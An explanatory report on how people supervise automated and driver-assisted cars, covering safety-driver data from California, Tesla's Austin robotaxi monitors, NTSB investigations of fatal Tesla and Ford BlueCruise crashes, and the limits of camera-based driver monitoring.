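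Whether Vasquez deserved punishment depends on what she knew and chose to do, which is a separate question from whether Uber's test was safe. The test's safety depended on what Uber could expect from the people it employed, including those who would break the rules. Uber caught 18 safety drivers violating its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, so it had good reason to expect more violations. A second person or a camera that raises an alarm could interrupt a driver looking at a phone, whatever the reason.

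The Tempe crash shows that a trained and apparently well-rested safety driver can spend a third of a trip looking away from the road without the employer noticing. It does not show how common this was, or how much the risk rose when Uber removed the second person. Crash records would not have revealed the problem either. Uber's vehicles had been involved in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. The 18 phone violations cannot be converted into a rate, because Uber kept records only of the video checks that found an infraction and could not document the total.

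## The record of trained safety drivers in test fleets and robotaxis

Companies do not publish how often their safety drivers look away from the road, so researchers cannot tell whether the safety driver in Tempe was typical. They have published how often their safety drivers took control and how often their cars hit something, mostly because California required it.

### Choosing and training safety drivers

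In the early California tests, companies hired people from outside the software industry so that they would judge the ride as ordinary drivers would. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) describes the training Google reported to the state. Drivers had to prove their skills in normal conditions and against test hazards such as a traffic circle and simulated rain. On the road, their instructions were to take control whenever they felt it necessary, even if the ride was merely uncomfortable.

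Detailed standards for the job came later. SAE International's first guidance on road testing, J3018, appeared in 2015 and barely covered the backup driver, according to Gardner Web. A revision after the Tempe crash noted that drivers of early prototypes, who intervene often, need different skills from drivers of more advanced vehicles. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, then published fuller guidance, *Best Practice for in-vehicle fallback test driver (safety operator) selection* (2019). Under this guidance, a company selects its drivers, trains them in basic driving and in operating the automation, introduces them to public roads, and re-evaluates them periodically. The AVSC also recommends routines before and after each shift.

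SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), a later edition of J3018, covers test vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 with a safety driver on board, but not remote driving.

No federal rule requires companies to manage the risks of road testing in this way, according to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. Companies can send NHTSA a safety self-assessment, but NHTSA does not evaluate it. Some states have their own requirements, but many do not. A company may therefore be free to decide whether to put a second person in the car or limit time at the wheel, as Uber did after the Tempe crash.

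Under rules California adopted in April 2026, a company must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before testing a car without one, or 500,000 miles for a heavy truck (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The safety driver must monitor the surroundings, the vehicle's steering and braking, and the automated system's decisions, and be able to take over immediately.

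### What California's reports record

From 2014, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies with testing permits to report "disengagements" every year, meaning switches from automated to manual driving because of a technical failure or another concern. A disengagement is automatic if the car detects a problem and alerts the driver, and manual if the driver decides to take over. Companies also reported their mileage and the circumstances of each disengagement, and had to report any collision separately within ten business days.

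California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) counts more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. The total excludes miles driven in simulation, on private roads, in other states, with Level 2 systems, or by services running under a deployment permit. Tesla reported no test miles in California for the sixth year in a row (Goytia, *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*, 2026), so the state has no recent disengagement data for the company.

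### Less than a second after an alert

The reports published from 2015 to 2017 also included reaction times, which the DMV defined as the time from the alert until the driver took manual control. Dixit and colleagues analysed 652 system failures in the first year of reports. Google's drivers took 0.83 seconds on average and Mercedes-Benz's took 0.84. The other companies that reported times gave only upper limits, such as "less than 1 second". Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles*, added a second year and more manufacturers and found an average of 0.85 seconds.

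These drivers responded much faster than the 2.7-second average in takeover experiments, probably because their job was to watch the road, while most participants were doing something else. Vasquez took 3 seconds to respond to an alert on the evening of the Tempe crash, which would have been very slow for a Google driver.

Some drivers reacted much more slowly than average. The standard deviation of reaction times at Mercedes-Benz was 0.90 seconds, larger than the mean. Volkswagen reported one reaction time of nearly four hours, which Banerjee and colleagues suspected was an error.

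A more serious limitation is that timing starts only when the car raises an alert, so the figures exclude the time a driver needs to notice a hazard the car has missed, as the driver in Tempe had to do.

Both studies found that reaction times rose as a company's test cars covered more miles, and both attributed this to drivers trusting the cars more. The correlations were between 0.11 and 0.19, so mileage accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation in reaction times. Because the mileage was totaled for each company and not for each driver, new drivers or a change in the kinds of failure could have produced the trend without any individual becoming less alert.

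### Why disengagement counts do not measure supervision

Manual disengagement counts include only the problems that safety drivers noticed. A driver who watches television and never intervenes produces no manual disengagements, so a low count may mean that the car drives well or that the driver is not paying attention.

The disengagement rate can also fall without any change in the car. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that drivers may disengage less often as they come to trust a vehicle. Dixit and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the monthly rates of automatic and manual disengagements, and concluded that drivers who had seen the system fail were quicker to distrust it. But immature software would also produce this correlation, because it would cause more disengagements of both kinds.

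Many disengagements have little to do with danger. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) found that drivers initiated an average of 86 percent of disengagements in the 2022 and 2023 reports, some purely out of caution. Only 4 percent of the reports contained a distinct description of what had happened. *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* explains that when software disengages by itself, the cause is often a failed internal check that poses no immediate risk.

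Companies also counted disengagements differently. Google reported a manual disengagement only if safety had required the driver to take over immediately, while Bosch and GM Cruise classed all of theirs as planned tests. In the first year, Google reported 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles, and Mercedes-Benz reported 1,024 in about 1,700 miles. Some of that gap must come from differences in the quality of the cars, but the reports do not show how much.

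The DMV says it did not design the reports to compare companies, but people use them as a safety score. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog criticized the robotaxi developer Nuro because its average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Nuro's cars may have become worse, but harder routes or more cautious drivers could also explain the fall.

California has now abandoned disengagement reporting, which "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies must instead report hard braking and system failures that made a test driver take over. The proposed threshold for hard braking was a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, slowing the car by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. These events are closer to danger than routine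 disengagements are. But the data will still omit any hazard that both the car and the driver miss and that passes harmlessly.

### How a better car can make testing more dangerous

Koopman and Osyk argue in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) that the safety of a test depends on the car and its driver together. The rate of harm is the car's failure rate, *r*, multiplied by the share of failures the driver does not correct, *m*, as in the earlier reliability example.

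The share of the car's mistakes that the driver fails to catch, *m*, depends on how often the car makes them, *r*. A driver whose car makes a mistake every few minutes expects another one soon and stays alert, but may become complacent as mistakes grow rare. If *r* falls to a tenth of its former value but *m* rises more than tenfold, the test becomes more dangerous even though the car has improved.

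This stage cannot last if the car keeps improving. The share of failures the driver misses, *m*, cannot exceed 1, and once it stops rising, any further fall in *r* reduces the harm. A tenfold improvement can increase the danger only if the driver missed less than a tenth of failures beforehand. Koopman and Osyk therefore expect the greatest danger in the middle of development, when the car still fails too often to be safe alone but too rarely to keep its driver attentive.

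A company should supervise its drivers more strictly as the car's automation improves, and relax that supervision only when the car alone is nearly as safe as an ordinary driver. Uber did the opposite when it removed the second person from its cars.

The argument is logically sound, but Koopman and Osyk illustrated it with hypothetical curves. The formula alone can't establish whether or when a real test programme passes through a more dangerous stage. That requires data on the rate of dangerous failures, including those nobody noticed at the time, and the share that drivers corrected at each stage of development. A company could estimate both by searching its driving logs for missed hazards and replaying interventions in simulation to see what would have happened without them. It would also need video of the drivers to tell whether they missed a hazard because they were looking away or because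 they misjudged it.

Reaction times in California rose slightly, which fits the argument, but the data cover only failures that triggered an alert from the car. Koopman and Osyk are most concerned about failures that drivers have to notice on their own.

### The case for safety drivers

Between September 2014 and November 2015, Google's test drivers made 69 manual disengagements that the company considered necessary for safety. Google's simulations of these disengagements indicated that 13 had prevented a collision, or about one for every 32,600 miles driven. Its cars had nine collisions in the same period, and Dixit and colleagues judged the other driver to be at fault in all of them.

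This is good evidence that trained safety drivers can catch dangerous mistakes in ordinary testing, but it is too little to show how reliably they do so. Even if Google's drivers missed no preventable collision in that period, 13 successes out of 13 are statistically compatible with missing one in five. Showing that they miss fewer than 1 percent would take about 300 successes in a row. At Google's rate, that would take nearly 10 million miles, slightly more than all companies with California testing permits drove combined in 2025.

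In February 2016, one of Google's cars caused a collision because it wrongly predicted that another vehicle would give way. The car was still in automated mode, which means the safety driver had not taken over.

Collisions in the early tests were mostly minor. Banerjee and colleagues counted 42 in 1.1 million miles. None caused a serious injury, and in more than 80 percent the vehicles' speeds differed by less than 10 mph. Axios' *People cause most California autonomous vehicle accidents* reviewed another 54 collisions and found people outside the test car at fault in most of them. When the test car was at fault, a person was usually driving it manually.

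The automation or its supervisor may have contributed to a crash regardless of who was legally at fault. Banerjee and colleagues describe a case in which a Waymo car decided to yield to a pedestrian but did not stop. The safety driver took over and braked, and a car changing lanes behind rear-ended the Waymo. The safety driver had recognised the problem but had few safe options left.

Supervised mileage has grown considerably since then. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) records 3.9 million miles with a safety driver in the year to November 2024, along with about 550,000 driverless miles. But deaths are too rare for this mileage to reveal much about the death rate. California had about one road death per 108 million miles in the figures Dixit and colleagues used, so ordinary drivers covering 9 million miles a year would cause about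 one death every 12 years.

*Safety Drivers for Robocars* accepts that testing puts the public at risk and compares it to letting teenage beginners drive, at first with an adult beside them. Society tolerates the risk from beginners because there is no other way to produce experienced drivers. The comparison supports allowing some risk in testing, but it does not justify testing without a second person or a camera, since a company can use either to reduce that risk.

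### Tesla's safety monitors in Austin

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about ten Model Y cars. Each had an employee called a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*. The monitor had no steering wheel or pedals but kept a finger ready on a button that would stop the car, Electrek reported. Engadget's *Tesla's first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* also describes on-screen buttons for pulling over and stopping in the lane.

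Futurism reported that in the first days of the service, a monitor prevented a collision by pressing "Stop in Lane" when a robotaxi turned towards a space that a UPS truck was reversing into. But a monitor in the passenger seat could not steer around a hazard or accelerate away from one. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else* describes a ride in which the car could not complete a left turn into a parking lot. The monitor had to get out in the middle of the road, move to the driver's seat and make the turn.

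When Tesla extended its robotaxi service to highways on 1 September 2025, it moved the monitor to the driver's seat. Electrek thought having the monitor elsewhere in the car had been less safe, but not by much at low city speeds. In January 2026 Tesla began offering a few rides with no monitor, and by June the whole Austin fleet was running without monitors, according to Basenor's *Tesla Austin Robotaxi Fleet Goes Fully Unsupervised at One Year* (2026).

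Tesla reported 17 robotaxi crashes to NHTSA from July 2025 to March 2026, all with a monitor in the car. EVWire, which reproduced the reports, puts the average speed at 5.9 mph and lists no major injuries. A monitor could hardly have prevented some of these crashes. In March 2026, for example, a robotaxi was waiting to turn left when the car behind drove into it.

In at least two of the crashes, a remote operator was driving and was expected to prevent a collision, with the monitor as backup. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that both monitors were behind the wheel, but one of these crashes happened in July 2025, when Tesla's monitors still rode in the passenger seat. The monitor's seat matters because a monitor at the wheel could have braked and steered. In July 2026 Walford reported another crash that Tesla had formally classified as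 a remote-operator collision.

For most of this period, Tesla had the descriptions of all its robotaxi crashes redacted as confidential business information, while Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro published theirs. According to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026), Tesla took five months to add minor injuries and a hospitalisation to one July 2025 crash report. In May 2026 Tesla refiled its older robotaxi reports without the redactions. It still redacts reports on owners' cars, including its explanations for two fatal crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes (Popa, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, 2026).

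EVXL put the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis at one per 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes and an estimated 800,000 miles. EVXL compared this with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, but Tesla has to report minor bumps that would never be reported to the police. For minor collisions alone, Electrek put the robotaxis' rate at about four times that of human drivers.

Neither comparison shows how well the monitors did their job. In March 2026 Tesla was not disclosing its monthly mileage or how often monitors intervened. If the monitors could have prevented all 17 crashes and did prevent 17 others, they caught half of the car's dangerous failures. If they prevented 170 others, they caught 91 percent.

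## Investigations of crashes in privately owned cars

An owner supervising a Level 2 car has no employer to review video of their driving. Much of the detailed evidence about how owners fail comes from NTSB crash investigations. In six of these crashes, from 2016 to 2024, neither the automation nor the driver stopped the car for a large object in its path.

### Four Tesla crashes, 2016 to 2019

The first four investigations all involved Teslas on Autopilot.

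| Crash | What the car hit | Evidence about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, 2016 | The side of a truck | Steering force detected for 25 seconds in 37 minutes on Autopilot |
| Culver City, California, 2018 | A parked fire truck with its lights flashing | Hands detected on the wheel for 51 seconds in the last 13 minutes 48 seconds |
| Mountain View, California, 2018 | A highway barrier | Playing a game on a phone |
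| Delray Beach, Florida, 2019 | The side of a truck | No response to an obvious hazard |

Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by measuring the force they applied to the steering wheel. This is a weak measure, because a driver can watch the road with their hands in their lap. In the Williston, Culver City and Delray Beach crashes, the NTSB instead inferred from the drivers' failure to react that they had probably stopped paying attention, since the hazards were obvious and an attentive driver would have had enough time to react.

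The argument is weakest for the Culver City crash, where the Tesla was behind a large vehicle that hid the fire truck until that vehicle changed lanes. With nothing left to follow, the Tesla sped up and hit the fire truck at 31 mph, injuring nobody. The driver said he had been looking ahead but could not see the truck in time. A witness said the driver had been looking down at what seemed to be a mobile device. Levin and Beene (2019), in *Tesla’s Autopilot System Was Partly to Blame for 2018 Crash*, report that the car had displayed four warnings to hold the wheel and sounded one, and that it detected no hands on the wheel in the final 3 minutes 41 seconds. The driver had obtained the manual but not read it.

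In all four cases, the NTSB's probable cause included inattention or distraction from overreliance on the automation. For Williston and Culver City, the agency also faulted Autopilot's design, which in Culver City "permitted the driver to disengage from the driving task". Tesla replied that it had since adjusted the intervals between warnings.

Ford's BlueCruise avoids two weaknesses that the NTSB had criticized in other systems. It tracks the driver's eyes with a camera, and its hands-free mode works only on highways that Ford has approved. The two BlueCruise crashes of 2024 therefore show how drivers can fail even with better safeguards.

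### San Antonio, February 2024

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was travelling home to Houston on Interstate 10 with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. He was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. His Mach-E was going 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone when it hit a Honda CR-V that was stationary in the middle lane, killing the CR-V's driver. The Mach-E's records show no braking or evasive steering by the driver or the system.

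The driver monitoring system recorded where he was looking five times a second. The table adds the distance the car covered during each glance.

| Seconds before impact | Looking at | Duration | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | 1.4 s | 47 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | 1.6 s | 53 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | 1.0 s | 33 m |
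| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

He looked at the road for a total of one second. The system gave no alert during these five seconds because each glance restarted its timer.

It had already alerted him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds and possibly 8. The NTSB added these two periods to the 4 seconds in the table and concluded that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That slightly overstates what the records show, because most of the first period came before the last 30 seconds began. A more accurate figure would be 14 to 20 of the last 34 to 37 seconds.

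The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda from 1,300 feet (396 metres), or about 12 seconds away. The Mach-E needed about 112 metres to stop with firm braking of 5 metres per second squared, so an attentive driver would have had about 8.5 seconds to recognise the danger and start braking.

The driver would have needed some of that time to work out that the Honda was not moving. At a distance at night, a stationary car looks much like a moving one, and the main clue is that it grows larger as the driver approaches. Drivers on a quiet highway also do not expect a stopped car in the middle lane. The NTSB cites an experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. When only 1 percent of the clips contained a hazard, participants missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 percent of the time. This helps explain how the driver, who told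 police "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," could glance at the road three times without reacting.

Another driver, travelling in the same lane in a Chevrolet with no cruise control, avoided the Honda by moving quickly to the right. She saw the crash in her mirror 5 to 15 seconds later, so the NTSB concluded that the Mach-E had not been directly behind her and that her car had not blocked the Mach-E driver's view of the Honda.

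Investigators could not establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment. The Mach-E driver carried a second phone linked to an internet calling service, and Google, which owned the number, did not supply the records despite several subpoenas. The investigators found no evidence that he was fatigued. A camera image from two seconds before impact shows his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open, but he may have been looking down, since the gaze data indicate he was looking at the screen at that moment.

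The NTSB determined that the probable cause was driver distraction, likely by the navigation system, due to overreliance on BlueCruise. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor.

Better emergency braking might have saved the Honda's driver even with nobody watching the road. A US standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 requires automatic braking to prevent a collision with a stationary car at up to 62 mph, and at least to activate at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. In a study the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76 percent at 74 mph and below 1 percent at 39 mph.

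### Philadelphia, March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Mach-E on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia using hands-free BlueCruise. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, killing both men. One was standing beside the cars and the other was getting out. Again, neither the driver nor the system braked or steered away.

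The driver had switched to hands-free mode 86 seconds before the crash. Twenty-six seconds before impact, the car alerted her for looking away for at least 5 seconds, and within 3 seconds it recorded her eyes back on the road. It also recorded her as looking through the windshield throughout the last 5 seconds. However, the camera image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark, rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using a phone, and the system could not distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road behind it.

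Phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, but they would not show use of other apps, and investigators never gained access to the phone. The only evidence of phone use is therefore one image and the driver's failure to react.

The evidence of drinking is much stronger. A hospital measured 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of serum, the liquid part of blood, about three and a half hours after the crash. Serum contains more alcohol than whole blood, so the NTSB divided by 1.2, and then added back what her body would have eliminated at 0.01 to 0.025 grams per decilitre an hour:

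0.126 / 1.2 = 0.105

0.105 + 3.5 × 0.01 = 0.14

0.105 + 3.5 × 0.025 = 0.19

Pennsylvania presumes impairment at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 percent. A separate test found the active ingredient of cannabis in the driver's blood, but the NTSB could not determine how much it had affected her because it did not know when the sample was taken or how often she used cannabis.

Speed also reduced the time she had. The road's curve allowed a clear view of the Elantra from at least 524 feet (160 metres) away. The table assumes firm braking at 5 metres per second squared.

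| | At 71 mph | At 45 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first clear view to impact | 5.0 s | 7.9 s |
| Distance needed to stop | 101 m | 40 m |
| Time available before braking must start | 1.9 s | 5.9 s |

A sober, attentive driver at 71 mph could have gained some time by braking harder, and might have steered around the Elantra. But 1.9 seconds is less than the average takeover time in experiments. The driver may have had even less, because a Hyundai Genesis ahead of her swerved around the stopped cars and may have hidden them until then. The module that tracked vehicles ahead kept only two seconds of data before the impact, so investigators could not tell when the Genesis moved over. The NTSB's view that she had an adequate opportunity to respond would be much easier to defend if she had been driving at the speed limit.

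The car's sensors detected a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, but with a confidence level of 0, and emergency braking required a level of 5. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and her distraction, likely by a phone. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. It also listed as contributing factors the speeding and Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run without the feature that limits cruising speed based on road signs. Even with that feature on, a driver could have set the car to 65 mph in the work zone. Prosecutors charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in April 2026, according to *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars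 aren’t actually safer* (Funk, 2026).

### The overreliance finding and Ford's reply

In both crashes, the evidence that the driver was inattentive is stronger than the evidence that overreliance on BlueCruise was the reason. People also look at screens and phones when they drive manually. To show that BlueCruise caused the inattention, investigators would need to know how these two drivers would have behaved without it.

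The evidence of overreliance is reasonably good in the San Antonio crash. The driver had bought the car new, it had covered nearly 12,000 miles, and he kept returning to the screen after two alerts. The evidence is weaker in the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB thought the driver had probably held her phone at the top of the steering wheel to avoid alerts, but that is also a convenient place to hold a phone. She was also so drunk that she might have hit the Elantra in any car. Crashes involving alcohol-impaired drivers accounted for 30 to 32 percent of US road deaths from 2020 to 2023.

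However, alcohol and automation may not be separate causes. Philip Koopman, the researcher who analysed how better cars can make road testing riskier, told Funk that people obviously buy these systems planning to use them to get home drunk. If he is right, some of the harm from drunk driving should be attributed to automation. This is his opinion, though, and nothing in the investigation shows that the Philadelphia driver had such a plan.

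The NTSB also says that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either crash. That conclusion is consistent with the San Antonio crash, but the NTSB says in the same report that investigators could not determine how much experience the Philadelphia driver had.

Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was a key factor in the crashes, according to Noble's *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*. The company promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration".

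The statement about alcohol obscures an important difference between the crashes. The person supervising the automation was drunk in Philadelphia, but in San Antonio the driver of the stationary Honda had been drinking. Police found no sign of intoxication in the Mach-E driver there, although they relied on a roadside assessment. The absence of a defect is not very reassuring, because Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at these speeds.

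The NTSB asked Ford to make BlueCruise detect repeated short distractions and phones held in the driver's line of sight, limit speeding, and keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. Ford told Noble that version 1.4 and later already meet the last request. That change would not have affected either outcome, because emergency braking was on in both cars and never activated. NHTSA, which can enforce changes, was still conducting its own investigation.

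### Cases that do not fit the pattern

In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed Marta Avila, who was 76. The NTSB found in its preliminary report that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car had reached more than 70 mph, according to ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026). ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) also reports that the driver fully pressed the accelerator.

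The driver in Katy did intervene, and the intervention appears to have caused the crash. A preliminary report does not determine probable cause, so it does not establish whether the driver confused the pedals or pressed the accelerator for some other reason. Any system that lets a driver override it immediately will also carry out the driver's mistakes. Campbell (2026) notes in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that NHTSA is also investigating.

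In two other fatal crashes, which came to wider notice in 2026, the Tesla was the stationary car, unlike in the San Antonio crash. According to Popa, a 2020 Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida on the evening of 6 October 2025. One truck knocked it into another, killing the Tesla's 43-year-old driver. On 31 October, just after 3 a.m., another 2020 Model 3 stopped on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and its driver died when a pickup hit it from behind. In its reports to NHTSA, Tesla gave the cars' speed as 0 mph and said it had verified that driver assistance was engaged.

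Because of Tesla's redactions, the public record does not show why the cars stopped. The software may have braked for something that was not there, or the drivers may have braked themselves. The drivers may also have stopped responding, causing the cars to halt as designed. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, slows to about 6 mph or stops completely if a driver ignores a series of alerts.

More cases may follow. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths in November from partly redacted federal records. A record that the system was on reveals little about supervision, because it may not show where the driver was looking or whether anybody could have avoided the crash.

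### What crash investigations cannot show

Investigators can choose only among the crashes they hear about. A Pennsylvania police officer contacted the NTSB about the Philadelphia crash to ask whether it had experience with BlueCruise. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from the driver's post on an owners' forum. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 Level 2 crashes to NHTSA. Three were fatal, including the two Mach-E crashes. Investigators are much more likely to spend months reconstructing a fatal crash in unusual circumstances than a minor collision.

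When a driver supervises the car successfully, there is no crash to investigate. The six crashes, all involving inattentive drivers, therefore provide almost no evidence of how often owners are inattentive. Similarly, crash counts could not show how well Tesla's monitors did their job in Austin.

The same problem affects comparisons with the drivers who swerved in time. The Chevrolet driver's escape in San Antonio is weak evidence that people do better without automation, because it is on record only because a car running BlueCruise came along behind her. If she had hit the Honda, the NTSB would probably not have investigated, since police record thousands of ordinary rear-end collisions.

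Investigators also cannot tell from a single crash how much each cause contributed. Alcohol slows reactions, a phone delays when the driver sees the hazard, and speed leaves less time to see it and react. If the Philadelphia driver had been going 45 mph, she might have looked up in time despite the phone, or the emergency braking might have worked. If she had been sober, she might have driven more slowly or left the phone alone. The NTSB calls these "potentially interacting factors" and does not estimate how much each one contributed.

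## Driver monitoring systems and how well they hold attention

Ford's driver monitoring system registered no distraction in the last five seconds before either Mach-E crash, although one driver was looking mostly at a screen and the other was probably looking at a phone. Monitoring systems get drivers to respond to warnings, usually within about three seconds, but the evidence that drivers then understand the traffic any better is much weaker.

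### What the sensors measure

The simplest systems measure steering torque, the twisting force a driver applies to the wheel. The driver has to move the wheel slightly, so a hand resting on the rim can go undetected, while pressure from a knee can register as a hand. A capacitive wheel detects the touch of a hand electrically, so the driver doesn't have to turn it. Neither method detects where the driver is looking.

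Camera systems film the driver's face, estimate where the head and eyes are pointing, and assign each look to a zone such as the windshield or the central screen. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, calls a look an "owl" movement if the driver turns the head and a "lizard" movement if mainly the eyes move. A system that can no longer track the eyes may still detect owl movements but will miss lizard ones.

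Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) specifies that cameras should work for drivers aged 16 to 80, with any skin tone, and in light ranging from bright daylight to near darkness. If very dark sunglasses or a hand on top of the wheel prevent the camera from monitoring the driver, the car only has to alert the driver within ten seconds that monitoring has stopped.

Even with a clear view of the driver, the camera gives only an approximate gaze direction. According to the NTSB, Ford's system could be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees. At 100 metres, that is an error of about 7 metres, or two motorway lanes, so the system cannot determine which vehicle a driver is looking at.

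A driver can also look straight at a stopped car while thinking about something else, or notice it and expect the automation to brake. The NTSB cites research by Victor and colleagues in which drivers made the second mistake with their eyes on the hazard and their hands on the wheel. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding windows of opportunity* that no system on the market can determine what a driver is thinking. These systems can only infer attention from behaviour.

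Ford's camera system checks only for distraction, not for drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate feature detects drowsiness from variations in the driver's steering, but it cannot work while the car is steering itself.

### From the first warning to lockout

A BlueCruise driver who looks at the central screen for more than five seconds gets a visual warning and a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument display instead, the first warning is only visual, and the chime follows three seconds later. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a warning the driver can feel, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or a complete stop.

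Some systems also lock the driver out, keeping the automation off for a set period or for the rest of the trip. Mueller and colleagues documented the full sequence in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. Autopilot at that time relied on steering torque, so the sequence began when the car detected no force on the wheel, wherever the driver was looking.

| Stage | Warning | Duration when the sequence escalated |
|---|---|---|
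| 1 | Small grey icon of hands on a wheel, written message, flashing blue light, no sound | 13 s on average, 15 s at most |
| 2 | Red icon, faster flashing, one short tone | 3 s on average |
| 3 | Two short tones | Stages 3 and 4 together: 9 s on average |
| 4 | Large red icon and continuous tone; the car slows down and locks the driver out for the rest of the drive | |

A driver looking at a phone could easily miss the first stage because it makes no sound. At 70 mph, a car travels about 470 metres in 15 seconds. But the timing varied with the circumstances, and three sequences went directly from the first stage to the last.

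### Ford's timer and the phone test

Ford's five-second timer restarted whenever the camera detected the driver looking at the road, even for 0.2 seconds. A driver could therefore repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance back for 0.2 seconds without ever getting a warning. They would be looking away 96 percent of the time, and at 70 mph the car would travel 150 metres each time they looked away.

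The timer restarted each time the San Antonio driver glanced at the road, but the NTSB concluded that his glances were too short for him to recognise the Honda as a hazard.

Investigators of the Philadelphia crash tested whether a phone could mislead the camera. They seated a man in another Mach-E, matched his posture to the driver's in the image her car had recorded, and had him hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel. He looked at the phone and at markers on the windshield and just below it, and the investigators recorded which zone the software assigned to each glance.

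| Where he looked | Zone assigned |
|---|---|
| Top of the steering wheel, no phone | Instruments (off the road) |
| Phone held upright | Front windshield (on the road) |
| Phone held sideways | Front windshield (on the road) |

The camera sits on the steering column and points at the driver's face, so it could not see the phone between the wheel and the windshield. The man was three inches taller than the Philadelphia driver, and his position may not have matched hers exactly. But the test is good evidence that she could have used a phone there without triggering a warning.

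Ford could change the software to make the timer harder to restart, but a software change alone may not let the system detect an object that the camera cannot see.

### Euro NCAP's limits

Euro NCAP's rules are stricter than Ford's were.

| | Ford Mach-E, 2022 | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 s | Warning after 3 to 4 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not added up | Warning after a total of 10 s within 30 s, or an alternative method |
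| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 s | 2 s, according to the NTSB |
| Phone held above the wheel | Counted as looking at the road | Warning for full marks, but only for some positions |

The two-second figure may not be a fixed requirement. Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement* (2025), the edition the NTSB cites, defines repeated distraction as ending when the driver looks long enough to fully interpret the road situation. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the carmaker declares its own threshold for repeated glances and reset time, and testers use those values.

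The reset time matters because drivers could exploit a two-second rule too. Suppose a driver looks away three times for 2.9 seconds each, with 0.2-second glances at the road in between, and then watches the road for 2 seconds. No single look reaches 3 seconds, and the total of 8.7 seconds stays below 10 before the count restarts. Repeating this would let the driver look away 78 percent of the time without a warning. A system that added up all looks away over every 30 seconds, without restarting the count, would limit this to 33 percent.

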